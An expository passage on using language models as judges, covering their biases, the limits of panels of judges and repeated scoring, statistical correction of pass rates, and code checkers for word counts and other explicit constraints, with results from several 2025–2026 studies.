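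Cheaper judges can also reintroduce biases that have nearly disappeared in stronger ones. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which are mostly language models retrained to return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On unaltered pairs, they were about as accurate as the 2026 language models, whose verdicts typically cost 37 times as much. But swapping the order of the responses changed 8 to 24 more of their verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. Claiming that a majority favored one response changed 6 verdicts per 100 for the language model Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 for Perplexity Decider and Clef, two decision models built on it.

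## What repetition, panels of judges and statistical correction can repair

Developers can reduce some of these errors without giving the judge any tools. They can ask it the same question several times, split the question into smaller ones, combine the votes of several judges, or correct the final score using a small sample of responses that people have labelled.

### Both orders, repeated scores and separate criteria

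The standard precaution against position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie when the verdicts contradict each other. This doubles the number of judgments and can produce many ties. Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the responses for eight judges (four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2) on LLMBar, the adversarial set of 419 pairs. The smallest Qwen3 changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, and the MiniMax models on 11.7% to 14.7%.

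Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct for padding, because the extra words stay with the response in either position. The filler string that changed about 13% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts changed 54.7% of the smallest Qwen3's. Using a newer judge didn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in the two series, and accuracy clearly rose in only two, both between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%.

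Repeating a judgment and averaging the scores reduces random variation but not bias. If K scores are independent, the variance of their average is 1/K of the variance of a single score. At temperature 0, verdicts seldom change, so repetition is nearly pointless.

Another option is to ask the judge about one criterion at a time. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that writes marking criteria automatically and checks each one three times. The judge sees only the response and one criterion, without the original question. That is enough to check "says that air scatters blue light more than red", but not "answers the question". Splitting up a verdict makes mistakes easier to trace, but it doesn't make the judge capable of anything new. A judge that miscounts the seventeen words in response B may still miscount them when the word limit is the only criterion.

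### Reading the probabilities behind a score

Before a language model prints a score, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An ordinary judge prints one token and discards these probabilities. Suppose a judge using a five-point scale gives response 1 a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives response 2 a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. The most probable score is 5 for both, so they tie. Averaging the scores weighted by their probabilities gives 4.6 for response 1 and 4.9 for response 2, so response 2 ranks higher.

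Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combined this idea with repetition and separate criteria. If p(g) is the probability of score g, their final score is

the average of Σ g × p(g) over all criteria and repetitions

The test used Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks for agents, here meaning language models that run commands in a computer terminal. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared a successful attempt at a task with a failed one. Accuracy is how often it gave the successful attempt the higher score.

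| Extra computation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 20 score tokens instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 repetitions instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three criteria combined instead of any one alone | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the attempt met every requirement, its output had the right format, and its logs were free of errors. Reading more probabilities takes almost no extra compute, whereas sixteen repetitions take about sixteen times as much compute as one and gain less than three points.

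Some of the advantage over an ordinary judge comes from the treatment of ties. Kwok and colleagues ran 100 judgments on one pair of attempts to speed up a slow database query. The ordinary five-point judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and declared a tie the other 88 times. With probabilities over 20 levels, the judge was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties with coin flips would give it about 56 right, so breaking ties doesn't explain all of the gain on this pair.

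A larger comparison is less convincing. OpenAI does not reveal GPT-5.5's token probabilities, so the researchers passed the model's reasoning to Gemini and used Gemini's probabilities instead. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.1%, and the ties, which had made up 10.9% of pairs, disappeared. But the accuracy measure counts a tie as a failure, so tossing a coin for each tie would also have brought GPT-5.5 to just over 80%.

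The method is still useful for picking the best of several attempts. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, and 83.1% of attempts succeeded. Letting the judge pick one attempt per task raised the success rate to 86.5%, a gain of about three tasks, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. In another test, with 20 attempts per task, success rose from 52.6% to 67.4% when the judge compared every pair. A scheme with about a quarter fewer comparisons reached 67.1%. It first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, so that each is shown once first and once second, and then compares the rest only with the leaders.

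Gemini ran nothing in these tests, but the records it read already contained the results of execution. In the database example, the correct attempt let the original query run for five minutes and compared its output with the new query's. The failed attempt gave up on the original query and tested against an altered copy of the database. Gemini could identify this flaw because the record showed the commands. The Terminal-Bench results therefore give little evidence of how well a judge would do if given only the finished program. The method also helped on AIME, a mathematics competition, where selection by an ordinary pointwise judge raised accuracy from 71.5% to 83.3% and this method raised it to 90.0%.

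### Why more judges add so little

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right 94.2% of the time. Language models often make the same mistakes, though, so Yang and colleagues used a formula that allows for correlation. It assumes that each item has its own probability q that a judge gets it right. The average of q over all items is p, the accuracy of a single judge, and q varies between items according to a beta distribution with parameters

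α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. When ρ is close to 0, q is nearly the same for every item. When ρ is close to 1, the judges are almost always all right or all wrong. The probability that exactly k of K judges are right is then

C(K, k) × B(k + α, K − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from K, and B is the beta function. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, s is 1, so α is 0.8 and β is 0.2.

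| Of five judges | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three right | 20.48% | 8.06% |
| Exactly four right | 40.96% | 12.77% |
| All five right | 32.77% | 61.29% |
| Majority right | 94.21% | 82.12% |
| All five wrong | 0.03% | 5.91% |

So four extra judges add two points instead of fourteen. Even an unlimited number would reach only about 83%, because most judges are wrong on the remaining items, and adding votes there only makes a wrong majority more likely.

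Yang and colleagues measured even higher correlations. They formed juries by sampling the same model several times at temperature 0.7, and on LLMBar ρ was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. The formula's predictions of jury accuracy were typically off by 0.8 points on LLMBar and 0.4 on a second dataset, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 7.8 and 9.3. The formula had some advantage because the researchers estimated ρ from the same votes. The smallest Qwen3 scored 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% with one, three and five votes. This is a poor example of wasted votes, because independent voting should make a judge that is right less than half the time less accurate.

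Mixing different models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible.

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
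|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli expresses this as a number of independent votes by dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)φ, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On MNLI φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with that correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the MNLI result only to 72.2%. Choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to make them independent either, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

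This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because nobody knows which judge is best before seeing the gold labels. The panel also beat the worst judge on MNLI by more than seven points. The gold labels on the first three tests are majority votes of 100 people, and some of the majorities were narrow, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where most labels have a firmer basis.

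Disagreement within a panel is still a useful warning. On MNLI, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when they didn't. A developer could therefore send the disputed items to people. Unanimity is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent, since 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, rather than about 0.02%.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. A small Qwen3 model paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% on LLMBar, slightly below the 90.0% GLM-5.1 scored alone. Accuracy rose after the opening round, but some of that gain may not come from the debate, because the program counted any opening verdict it couldn't parse as a vote for the first response and didn't log how often this happened.

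### Correcting a pass rate with a labelled sample

A developer who only needs to know how often a model succeeds can accept that the judge makes mistakes and correct for them. People label a sample of responses, and the developer counts how often the judge accepts the correct ones (the true-accept rate) and the wrong ones (the false-accept rate). The formula that linked measured and true failure rates works for pass rates too, and solving it for the true pass rate gives

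true pass rate = (observed rate − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

If a judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, an observed pass rate of 66% means a true pass rate of (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that a judge with these rates overstates the pass rate of models whose true rate is below 75% and understates it for models above 75%.

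The labelled sample has to be fairly large. Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten points when the observed rate is 30%. That is an easy case, because it corresponds to a true pass rate of zero and the interval can only extend upwards. For the observed 66%, their formula gives an interval of roughly 52% to 69% from 200 labels, half of them on correct responses, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of other responses. Counting passes among 200 randomly chosen responses, without the judge, would give about 53% to 67%, so with a judge this poor the correction removes the bias but doesn't reduce the labelling needed.

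Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by starting from the human verdicts:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on everything − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 62% of the sample, while the judge passes 68% of the sample and 66% of the full set. The sample was slightly easier than the rest, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 62 − 2, or 60%. A poor judge gets a smaller λ, and when λ is zero the estimate uses only the human verdicts. Kohli cites a theorem showing that if the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

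Which responses people label also matters. Unell and colleagues draw 20 random subsets of the responses and choose the one on which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People then label only that subset. Estimating the judge's agreement with humans this way took 32.5% fewer labels. The method assumes that the other models are a reasonable stand-in for people.

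Some correction methods give inaccurate estimates when the labelled sample has a different pass rate from the full set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) presents a method that uses the judge's numerical scores and needs fewer labels than the pass-rate formula. When correct responses made up 30% or 70% of the labelled sample, this method's estimates were off by as much as 14 points, while the formula's average error stayed below 0.7 points. But the formula can handle a difference in pass rates only if the judge's two error rates are the same in the sample as in the full set.

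### When the judge's errors differ between systems

Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 60%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct responses from either. It accepts 30% of the first model's wrong responses but 45% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more persuasively. Overall, the judge accepts 66% of the first model's responses and 72% of the second's. If a developer measures the judge's error rates on the first model and uses them for both, the second model's corrected rate is (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 70%. The correction widens the second model's false lead from six points to ten.

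*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in the biology section of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The true accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points higher than that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows.

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
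| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Pass-rate formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Pass-rate formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

A second judge, Mistral Large, also gave the wrong sign with shared rates, at −21.8. It was nearly useless on Gemma's answers, where its true-accept rate exceeded its false-accept rate by only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this difference, so a small mismatch in the rates produces a large error in the estimate. Labelling a sample from each model is the right precaution, but it wasn't enough with a judge this poor. Prediction-powered inference got the sign right, but its interval missed the true value.

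The same thing can happen when researchers compare two prompts for the same models. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and measured how often follow-up prompts led them to make unsupported claims. An automatic scorer, which sent ambiguous responses to a language model, had an overall F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompt conditions, with each rate based on a few dozen responses at most.

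By the scorer's labels, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral request to reconsider. When another language model relabelled the same 300 matched cases, the difference fell to 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. For a different pair of prompts, Crayton tried to correct the difference statistically, using 48 labelled responses per prompt. The corrected difference was +3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to be useful. No human labelled these responses, so the study shows that the two automatic methods disagree, but not which is right.

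### Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the real ones, but the simple formula treats the estimates as exact. Shen and colleagues instead estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates together by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make both the labelled sample and the much larger set of judge verdicts most probable. They add the constraint that each error rate must fall within a range that the labelled sample makes plausible.

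If people have labelled 20 failures and the judge flagged 18 of them, the method restricts the true-positive rate to between about 78% and 94%. With 180 flagged out of 200, the range narrows to about 87% to 92%. These are 75% credible intervals, so the true rate will lie outside them fairly often, and the restriction then adds some bias. It also makes the estimate vary less between samples, which is worth the bias when labels are scarce. With plentiful labels, an unrestricted estimate can be better.

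In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best alternatives, which makes a typical error less than 5% smaller. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates for each group brought the reduction to about 30%, which makes a typical error roughly 16% smaller. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same model, so comparing two models still requires labels for both. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that how best to handle error rates that vary with the difficulty of each item is still an open question.

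Even exact error rates describe only the judge's average behaviour. In the example with a true pass rate of 60%, the judge accepts 66 responses out of 100, and the rates imply that 54 of these are correct and 12 are wrong, but they don't show which 12. Ranking models on a leaderboard doesn't require knowing this, but a developer who wants to show a user one answer, or reward one in training, needs a judge that can find any mistake in it.

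## Checking explicit constraints by reading and by running code

A program can find some kinds of mistakes with certainty. Response B to the question about the sky has seventeen words, five more than the user allowed, and one line of code will detect this. A text-only judge may miss the extra words, or wrongly reject a response as too long.

### Why models miscount

Before a language model receives a text, another program cuts the text into tokens and converts each one to a number. A common word is usually a single token, a rarer word may be several, and punctuation marks often have their own tokens. So the model can't tell directly from its input how many words a text has or how a word is spelled.

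The information is still there, though. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a letter's total in a text is the sum of its totals in the tokens:

count in the text = Σ count in each token

Because the set of possible tokens is finite, a language model could in principle learn how often each letter occurs in each token and add the counts to find the total for a word. If "breakfast" were split into the tokens "break" and "fast", for example, the model would add one "a" from each and get two.

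Small models mostly fail at counting letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families did about as well as random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1.

Tokens explain only part of these counting errors. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted the items in a list more accurately when the items were random strings, even though these took about four times as many tokens. One Qwen model, given lists of eleven multi-word items, answered "12" 85% of the time. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a mismatch between the count a model represents internally and the number it outputs, so some errors may arise after the counting.

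A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so a judge that must give its verdict straight away can only estimate the length of a 500-word text. Writing out the count first lets it do more computation, but it can make a mistake at each step.

In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 had to decide whether a text about project management had between 520 and 540 words, excluding headings. It estimated the length of each sentence, added these up and got 720. It judged this much too high, started again and got 653, then rejected the text as too long. Splitting the text at spaces gives 536 words, which is within the limits. GPT-4.1 did all its additions correctly but miscounted the words in individual sentences, and on the second attempt it overcounted all 33 of them. One sentence, "Every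 iteration pulls you closer to what users actually care about", has 11 words, which GPT-4.1 counted as 14 and then as 12.

### One instruction, divided between code and reading

Suppose a bookshop asks a chatbot to tell a customer that an order will arrive on Monday instead of Friday. The message may have at most fifteen words, must not contain the letter "e", and has to sound apologetic. Three responses come back:

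- P: "Sorry! Your books will now show up on Monday. I know that is annoying."
- Q: "We are so sorry, but your books will not arrive until Monday."
- R: "Your books will show up on Monday, not Friday. Stop asking."

Two lines of Python test the word limit and the banned letter:

```
len(response.split()) <= 15
"e" not in response.lower()
```

The first line splits the response at spaces and counts the pieces. The second converts the response to lowercase, so that "E" also counts, and looks for an "e". The responses have 14, 12 and 11 words, so all three pass the word limit. Q fails the letter test because it contains "We", "are" and "arrive".

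No comparable line of code can check the tone. A program could search for the word "sorry", but it would pass "Sorry, not my problem" and fail "I wish I had good news". A judge has to read the responses, and it should easily recognize that R is rude.

The word limit and the banned letter are code-checkable constraints, because a short program, called a checker, can test them. The tone is a semantic constraint, because testing it requires understanding the text. The two kinds are also called hard and soft constraints. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives "exactly 100 words" as an example of a hard constraint and a specified emotional tone as an example of a soft one.

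*VerIF* (2025) combines the two kinds of check into one score. Code returns 1 if the response meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise, a language model does the same for the soft ones, and the system either averages or multiplies the results. R gets 1 from the code and 0 from the judge, so multiplying gives it 0 and averaging gives it 0.5, even though no bookshop would send the message.

Researchers have some choice over which constraints to check with code and which to give to a judge. *LIFT* (2026) uses code to check that a response contains the word "cards" three to six times, but sends requirements for a table to a judge. A program could easily detect a table, though not whether it compares the right things. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 constraints for business writing. It used a program to check "use positive language"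 and a judge to check "use given tone", although both are about how the text sounds.

Even a word count depends on how a word is defined. If hyphens separate words as spaces do, the project-management text has 552 words instead of 536, and GPT-4.1 was right to reject it, though for the wrong reason. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) defines a word and a sentence before generating its tasks, and uses the same definitions to check the responses. Each task comes with a human-written response that passes the checker, which proves that the task is possible. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) removes the symbols that mark bold, italics and headings before its checkers run. Otherwise, an eight-letter word in bold, with two asterisks on each side, could break a limit of eight characters per word.

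Checkers are short enough for language models to write on demand. *STAIF* (2026) asks a model for a function that tests only one constraint, and gives it a two-line example that checks a 32-word limit. A response that passes every checker may still be useless.

### A test with 429 known violations

Su and colleagues built a test set, VIFBENCH, to measure how well judges check instructions of this kind. Each of its 820 items consists of a writing instruction with two to ten constraints, a response, and a gold label. Code can check eight types of constraint, including total word count, words per sentence, required and banned keywords, and whether the text starts and ends with the same word. The two semantic types are topic and tone.

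The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write some responses that followed their instructions and others that violated them. For the first group, they ran Python checkers on each draft and sent the errors back to the model until a draft passed, allowing up to five attempts. For the second, they left one code-checkable constraint out of the instruction and tested whether the response violated it. They checked topic and tone themselves on a tenth of the responses. The final set had 391 responses that followed their instructions and 429 that did not.

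The table shows how GPT-4.1 did as a judge with five different methods. F1 is a single figure that is high only if precision and recall both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | False accepts, of 429 | False rejects, of 391 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 347 | 2 | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| Optimized step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
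| Three experts in one prompt | 117 | 60 | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| Logic solver without separate checkers | 81 | 49 | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Logic solver with separate checkers | 23 | 18 | 95.0% | 94.8% |

The plain text-only judge accepted 347 of the 429 violations, or 81%. Its F1 was 69.1%, only 4.5 points above the 64.6% that a judge would get by accepting every response without reading it. Some of the violations it accepted were obvious, such as a response of 239 words when the instruction asked for about 540.

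This was a weak form of text-only judging, however, because the prompt told GPT-4.1 to output only its verdict. It produced about seven tokens per item, which left it no chance to count and made wrong counts hard to notice. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before it answers, reached an accuracy of 79.6% with the same prompt.

Better prompts cut the total number of errors but replaced many false accepts with false rejects. An automatic method called GEPA rewrote the prompt for the step-by-step version. The new prompt has the judge list the constraints, check each one in turn, and fail the response for even a minor violation. False accepts fell from 347 to 41, while false rejects rose from 2 to 173, which is 44% of the good responses. This judge miscounted the project-management text, which shows how false rejects can happen. A judge that enforces a word limit strictly but counts badly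 will reject texts of the right length. Su and colleagues write that the GEPA prompt outperformed the plain one, which is true of accuracy but not of F1, their main measure.

The other prompt has GPT-4.1 play three experts, who must debate any disagreement. One checks whether the response follows the instruction literally, one considers what the user wanted, and one looks for shortcuts. The errors were better balanced, with 117 false accepts and 60 false rejects, but the judge still missed more than a quarter of the violations.

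The number of constraints in an instruction made no clear difference for either the plain judge or the method with separate checkers. GPT-4.1 had trouble with the word count, which is present even when the only other constraint is a topic.

### How NSVIF turns an instruction into checkers

The method in the last row of the table is called NSVIF. It is a tool-assisted judge that splits up an instruction as in the bookshop example, but does so automatically. It works in five steps:

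1. A language model lists the constraints in the instruction and writes a logical formula for how they combine. For the bookshop, the formula is "short enough and no 'e' and apologetic and says Monday". A conditional request such as "apologize if the order is late" would become "the order is not late, or the message apologizes".
2. The model classifies each constraint as code-checkable or semantic.
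3. For each code-checkable constraint, the model writes a Python program that contains the response and prints whether it passes. If the program crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. After that, NSVIF gives up on code and has the model judge the constraint by reading.
4. For each semantic constraint, the model writes a short yes-or-no question, such as whether the message sounds apologetic, and answers it in a separate call.
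5. A logic solver called Z3 combines the results. Z3 determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. For response R, the formula requires an apologetic tone and the result from step 4 is that the tone is not apologetic. These contradict each other, so NSVIF rejects the response and names the constraint that failed.

With GPT-4.1, NSVIF made 41 errors on the 820 items, compared with 349 for the plain judge. But it used 130 million input tokens, about 159,000 per response, while the plain judge used 0.8 million, about 1,000 per response. With other models, NSVIF used roughly 50 million.

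Telling a model which constraint it failed can help it correct its response. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow and sent it NSVIF's explanation after each attempt. GPT-4.1 produced an acceptable response to all nine in fewer than five rounds. When they told it only that the response was unacceptable, it failed on three of the nine even after 15 attempts and needed 11 attempts for another.

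### What the solver adds and what the checkers add

Unlike an ordinary judge, NSVIF uses a logic solver and runs separate checkers. Su and colleagues tried to measure what each contributes by testing a variant that keeps the solver but drops the checkers. In this variant, GPT-4.1 reads the response, decides whether it meets each constraint, and writes a program for the Z3 solver that records these decisions. The variant's F1 was 84.0%, compared with 78.9% for the best prompt without a solver and 94.8% for the full system.

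The solver probably contributed little to the first gain of about five points. The instructions that Su and colleagues print require the response to meet every constraint, so the formula just joins the constraints with "and", which needs no solver. The gain more likely came from making the model write each constraint on its own line in a program, which makes it harder to skip one.

The further gain of almost eleven points comes mostly from the checkers, especially for word counts, which the variant handled poorly. But the variant also ran some checks as code, so 84.0% may overstate what a judge can do by reading. In one of its programs, GPT-4.1 simply wrote down that the topic and tone were right, but included working Python code to search for the keywords and headings. The full system's advantage may also come partly from judging topic and tone in separate calls.

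VIFBENCH is close to a best case for this method, because each violation began with the removal of a constraint that code can check, and Python programs supplied the gold labels for those constraints. This is a sound way to label word counts, but the test contains few responses whose only fault is a wrong tone, so a judge that runs perfect checkers but judges tone poorly would still do well.

### Where NSVIF fails

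All 23 false accepts had the same cause. In step 3, the model has to copy the response into the program it writes, and in these cases GPT-4.1 changed the text while copying it, so that it met a constraint the original did not. The checker's verdict was correct for the altered text but not for the original response. This seems easy to prevent by having the program read the response from a file.

The 18 false rejects had more varied causes. Twelve were wrong verdicts on topic or tone, which no checker can fix. In four, GPT-4.1 failed to write a working checker, so NSVIF judged by reading instead and got the answer wrong. In one, the model added a constraint that wasn't in the instruction, and in the last it altered the text again.

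Each step depends on the model that carries it out, and weaker models gained less:

| Model | F1, plain judge | F1, NSVIF | Accuracy, plain judge | Accuracy, NSVIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 94.8% | 57.4% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.6% | 94.8% | 65.6% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.2% | 93.2% | 72.2% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 83.9% | 79.6% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 82.0% | 54.6% | 84.4% |
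| GPT-4o-mini | 66.6% | 37.3% | 54.1% | 60.4% |

GPT-4o sometimes missed that an instruction excluded headings from the word count, so it wrote a checker that counted them. DeepSeek-R1 was too strict about topic and tone.

The small GPT-4o-mini had a lower F1 score with NSVIF than without it. It extracted the constraints without mistakes in 734 of the 820 instructions, but misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of them. For instance, it often treated the topic as something code could check. It then tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education", which an essay on schools and teachers might not contain.

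Adding NSVIF raised the GPT-4o-mini judge's accuracy from 54.1% to 60.4%. On its own, the judge accepted nearly every response, including about 360 of the 429 violations. With NSVIF, it accepted only about 30 of the violations but rejected three quarters of the good responses. F1 fell sharply because, as defined here, it gives no credit for correct rejections. A developer who mainly wants to keep violations out might prefer the judge with NSVIF, although neither version is good enough to use.

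### Newer judges on one constraint at a time

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges more recent than GPT-4.1 (April 2025), including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test has 141 instructions with a total of 653 constraints, and the judge gives a separate verdict of "yes", "no" or "partial" on each constraint. A small Qwen model wrote the responses, because stronger models make too few mistakes to be informative. People supplied the gold labels, and three annotators who labelled the same tenth of the items agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88.

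One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." A judge should answer "yes" on the number of sentences and the grammar, and "no" on the letter, which occurs four times.

The researchers report accuracy and macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels so that the rare labels count as much as the common one. To measure inconsistency, they ran each judge five times at temperature 1 and counted the constraints on which the five verdicts were not all the same. They also ran each judge at temperature 0 with small changes to the prompt, such as reordering the constraints. The last row of the table shows calculated scores for a hypothetical judge that always answers "yes".

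| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdict varied over five runs | Verdict changed with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% |
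| Always "yes" | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% | 0% |

The accuracy figures are of little use on their own, because the gold label is "yes" for 555 of the 653 constraints and a judge that never finds a fault would score 0.850. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, beats that score by only five constraints. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fall below it, but their macro-F1 is about twice that of a judge that never finds a fault, because they do find faults. They also report faults that the annotators did not. GPT-5.2 made about 125 errors, and only 98 constraints had a label other than "yes", so at least about 27 of its errors were complaints about constraints labelled "yes".

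All the judges were weakest on partial compliance, such as when a response includes only some of the information the user asked for. The test had only 33 of these cases, so differences between individual judges on them mean little, but most judges gave too much credit, labelling them "yes" more often than "partial".

Letting a judge reason before answering improved macro-F1 for all four models the researchers tested with and without reasoning. It didn't always make verdicts more stable, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the share of constraints with varying verdicts rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. Changing the prompt corrected about as many verdicts as it made incorrect, so a judge's inconsistency doesn't measure how often it is wrong.

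Checkers would solve only a small part of this problem. The annotators sorted the constraints into eight types, and the three that code can often test (counts, formats and required words) make up 24% of the type labels. The other five include whether the response contains the right information, stays faithful to a source text or is factually correct. For several of the commercial judges, verdicts on faithfulness were among the most likely to change when the researchers altered the prompt or the wording of the response.

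*IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judges do better on numerical and format constraints than on other kinds, which seems to contradict VIFBENCH. This is probably because "numerical" covers very different tasks, and how far the judge has to count matters more than the type of constraint. A judge can see at a glance whether a response has three bullet points, but needs an exact count to tell 536 words from 546.

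### Why everyday constraints look easy

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) viewed text-only judges more favourably in *SEQUOR*. They collected 1,446 constraints from real conversations with chatbots, such as "All responses must be snarky", "Communicate completely in Dutch" and "Write 2 paragraphs". To test judges, they paired 500 of these constraints with 500 tasks, then had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each write one answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it. Four open models judged the answers correctly in 91.5% to 94.9% of cases and caught over 98% of the violations, whereas the plain GPT-4.1 judge caught 19% on VIFBENCH.

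Much of the difference comes from the kind of constraint. If a user asks for Dutch and the answer is in English, every sentence breaks the constraint, so a judge can notice without counting anything. The same is true of a polite answer that should have been snarky. Some constraints in the collection need exact checking, such as a limit of nine letters per word or 200 characters in total, but they are a minority of the examples that Canaverde and colleagues print.

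The violations were also easier to see. A model that breaks a rule deliberately usually breaks it thoroughly, whereas a model aiming for 530 words may write 550. The judge in *SEQUOR* considered one constraint at a time and could reason before answering, while the plain judge on VIFBENCH had to give a single verdict on up to ten constraints without reasoning first.

The choice of constraints also helped the judges. Canaverde and colleagues wanted objective constraints, so they kept only those on which three models agreed in at least 70% of cases. They then tested four judges, including those three models. This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but it removes many of the constraints that judges find difficult before the judges are tested.

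The judges were less reliable on answers that followed the constraint, rejecting between 9% and 15% of them. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the researchers assumed that a model told to follow a constraint had done so and inspected only some of the answers. The benchmark's chosen judge, GPT-oss-120B, accepted 88.3% of the answers presumed to comply. If the rest were wrongly rejected and the judge's errors were independent, a model that always followed the constraints would score only about 69% (0.883³) on the part of the benchmark where an answer must meet three constraints at once.

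Judges can also be too lenient about semantic constraints. Purpura and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score responses from 1 to 10 on constraints such as avoiding contradictions, and counted 5 or more as a pass. All seven models they tested passed the contradiction test over 99% of the time, which may reflect the threshold more than the models' ability. On a sample of 250 responses, the judge's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts.

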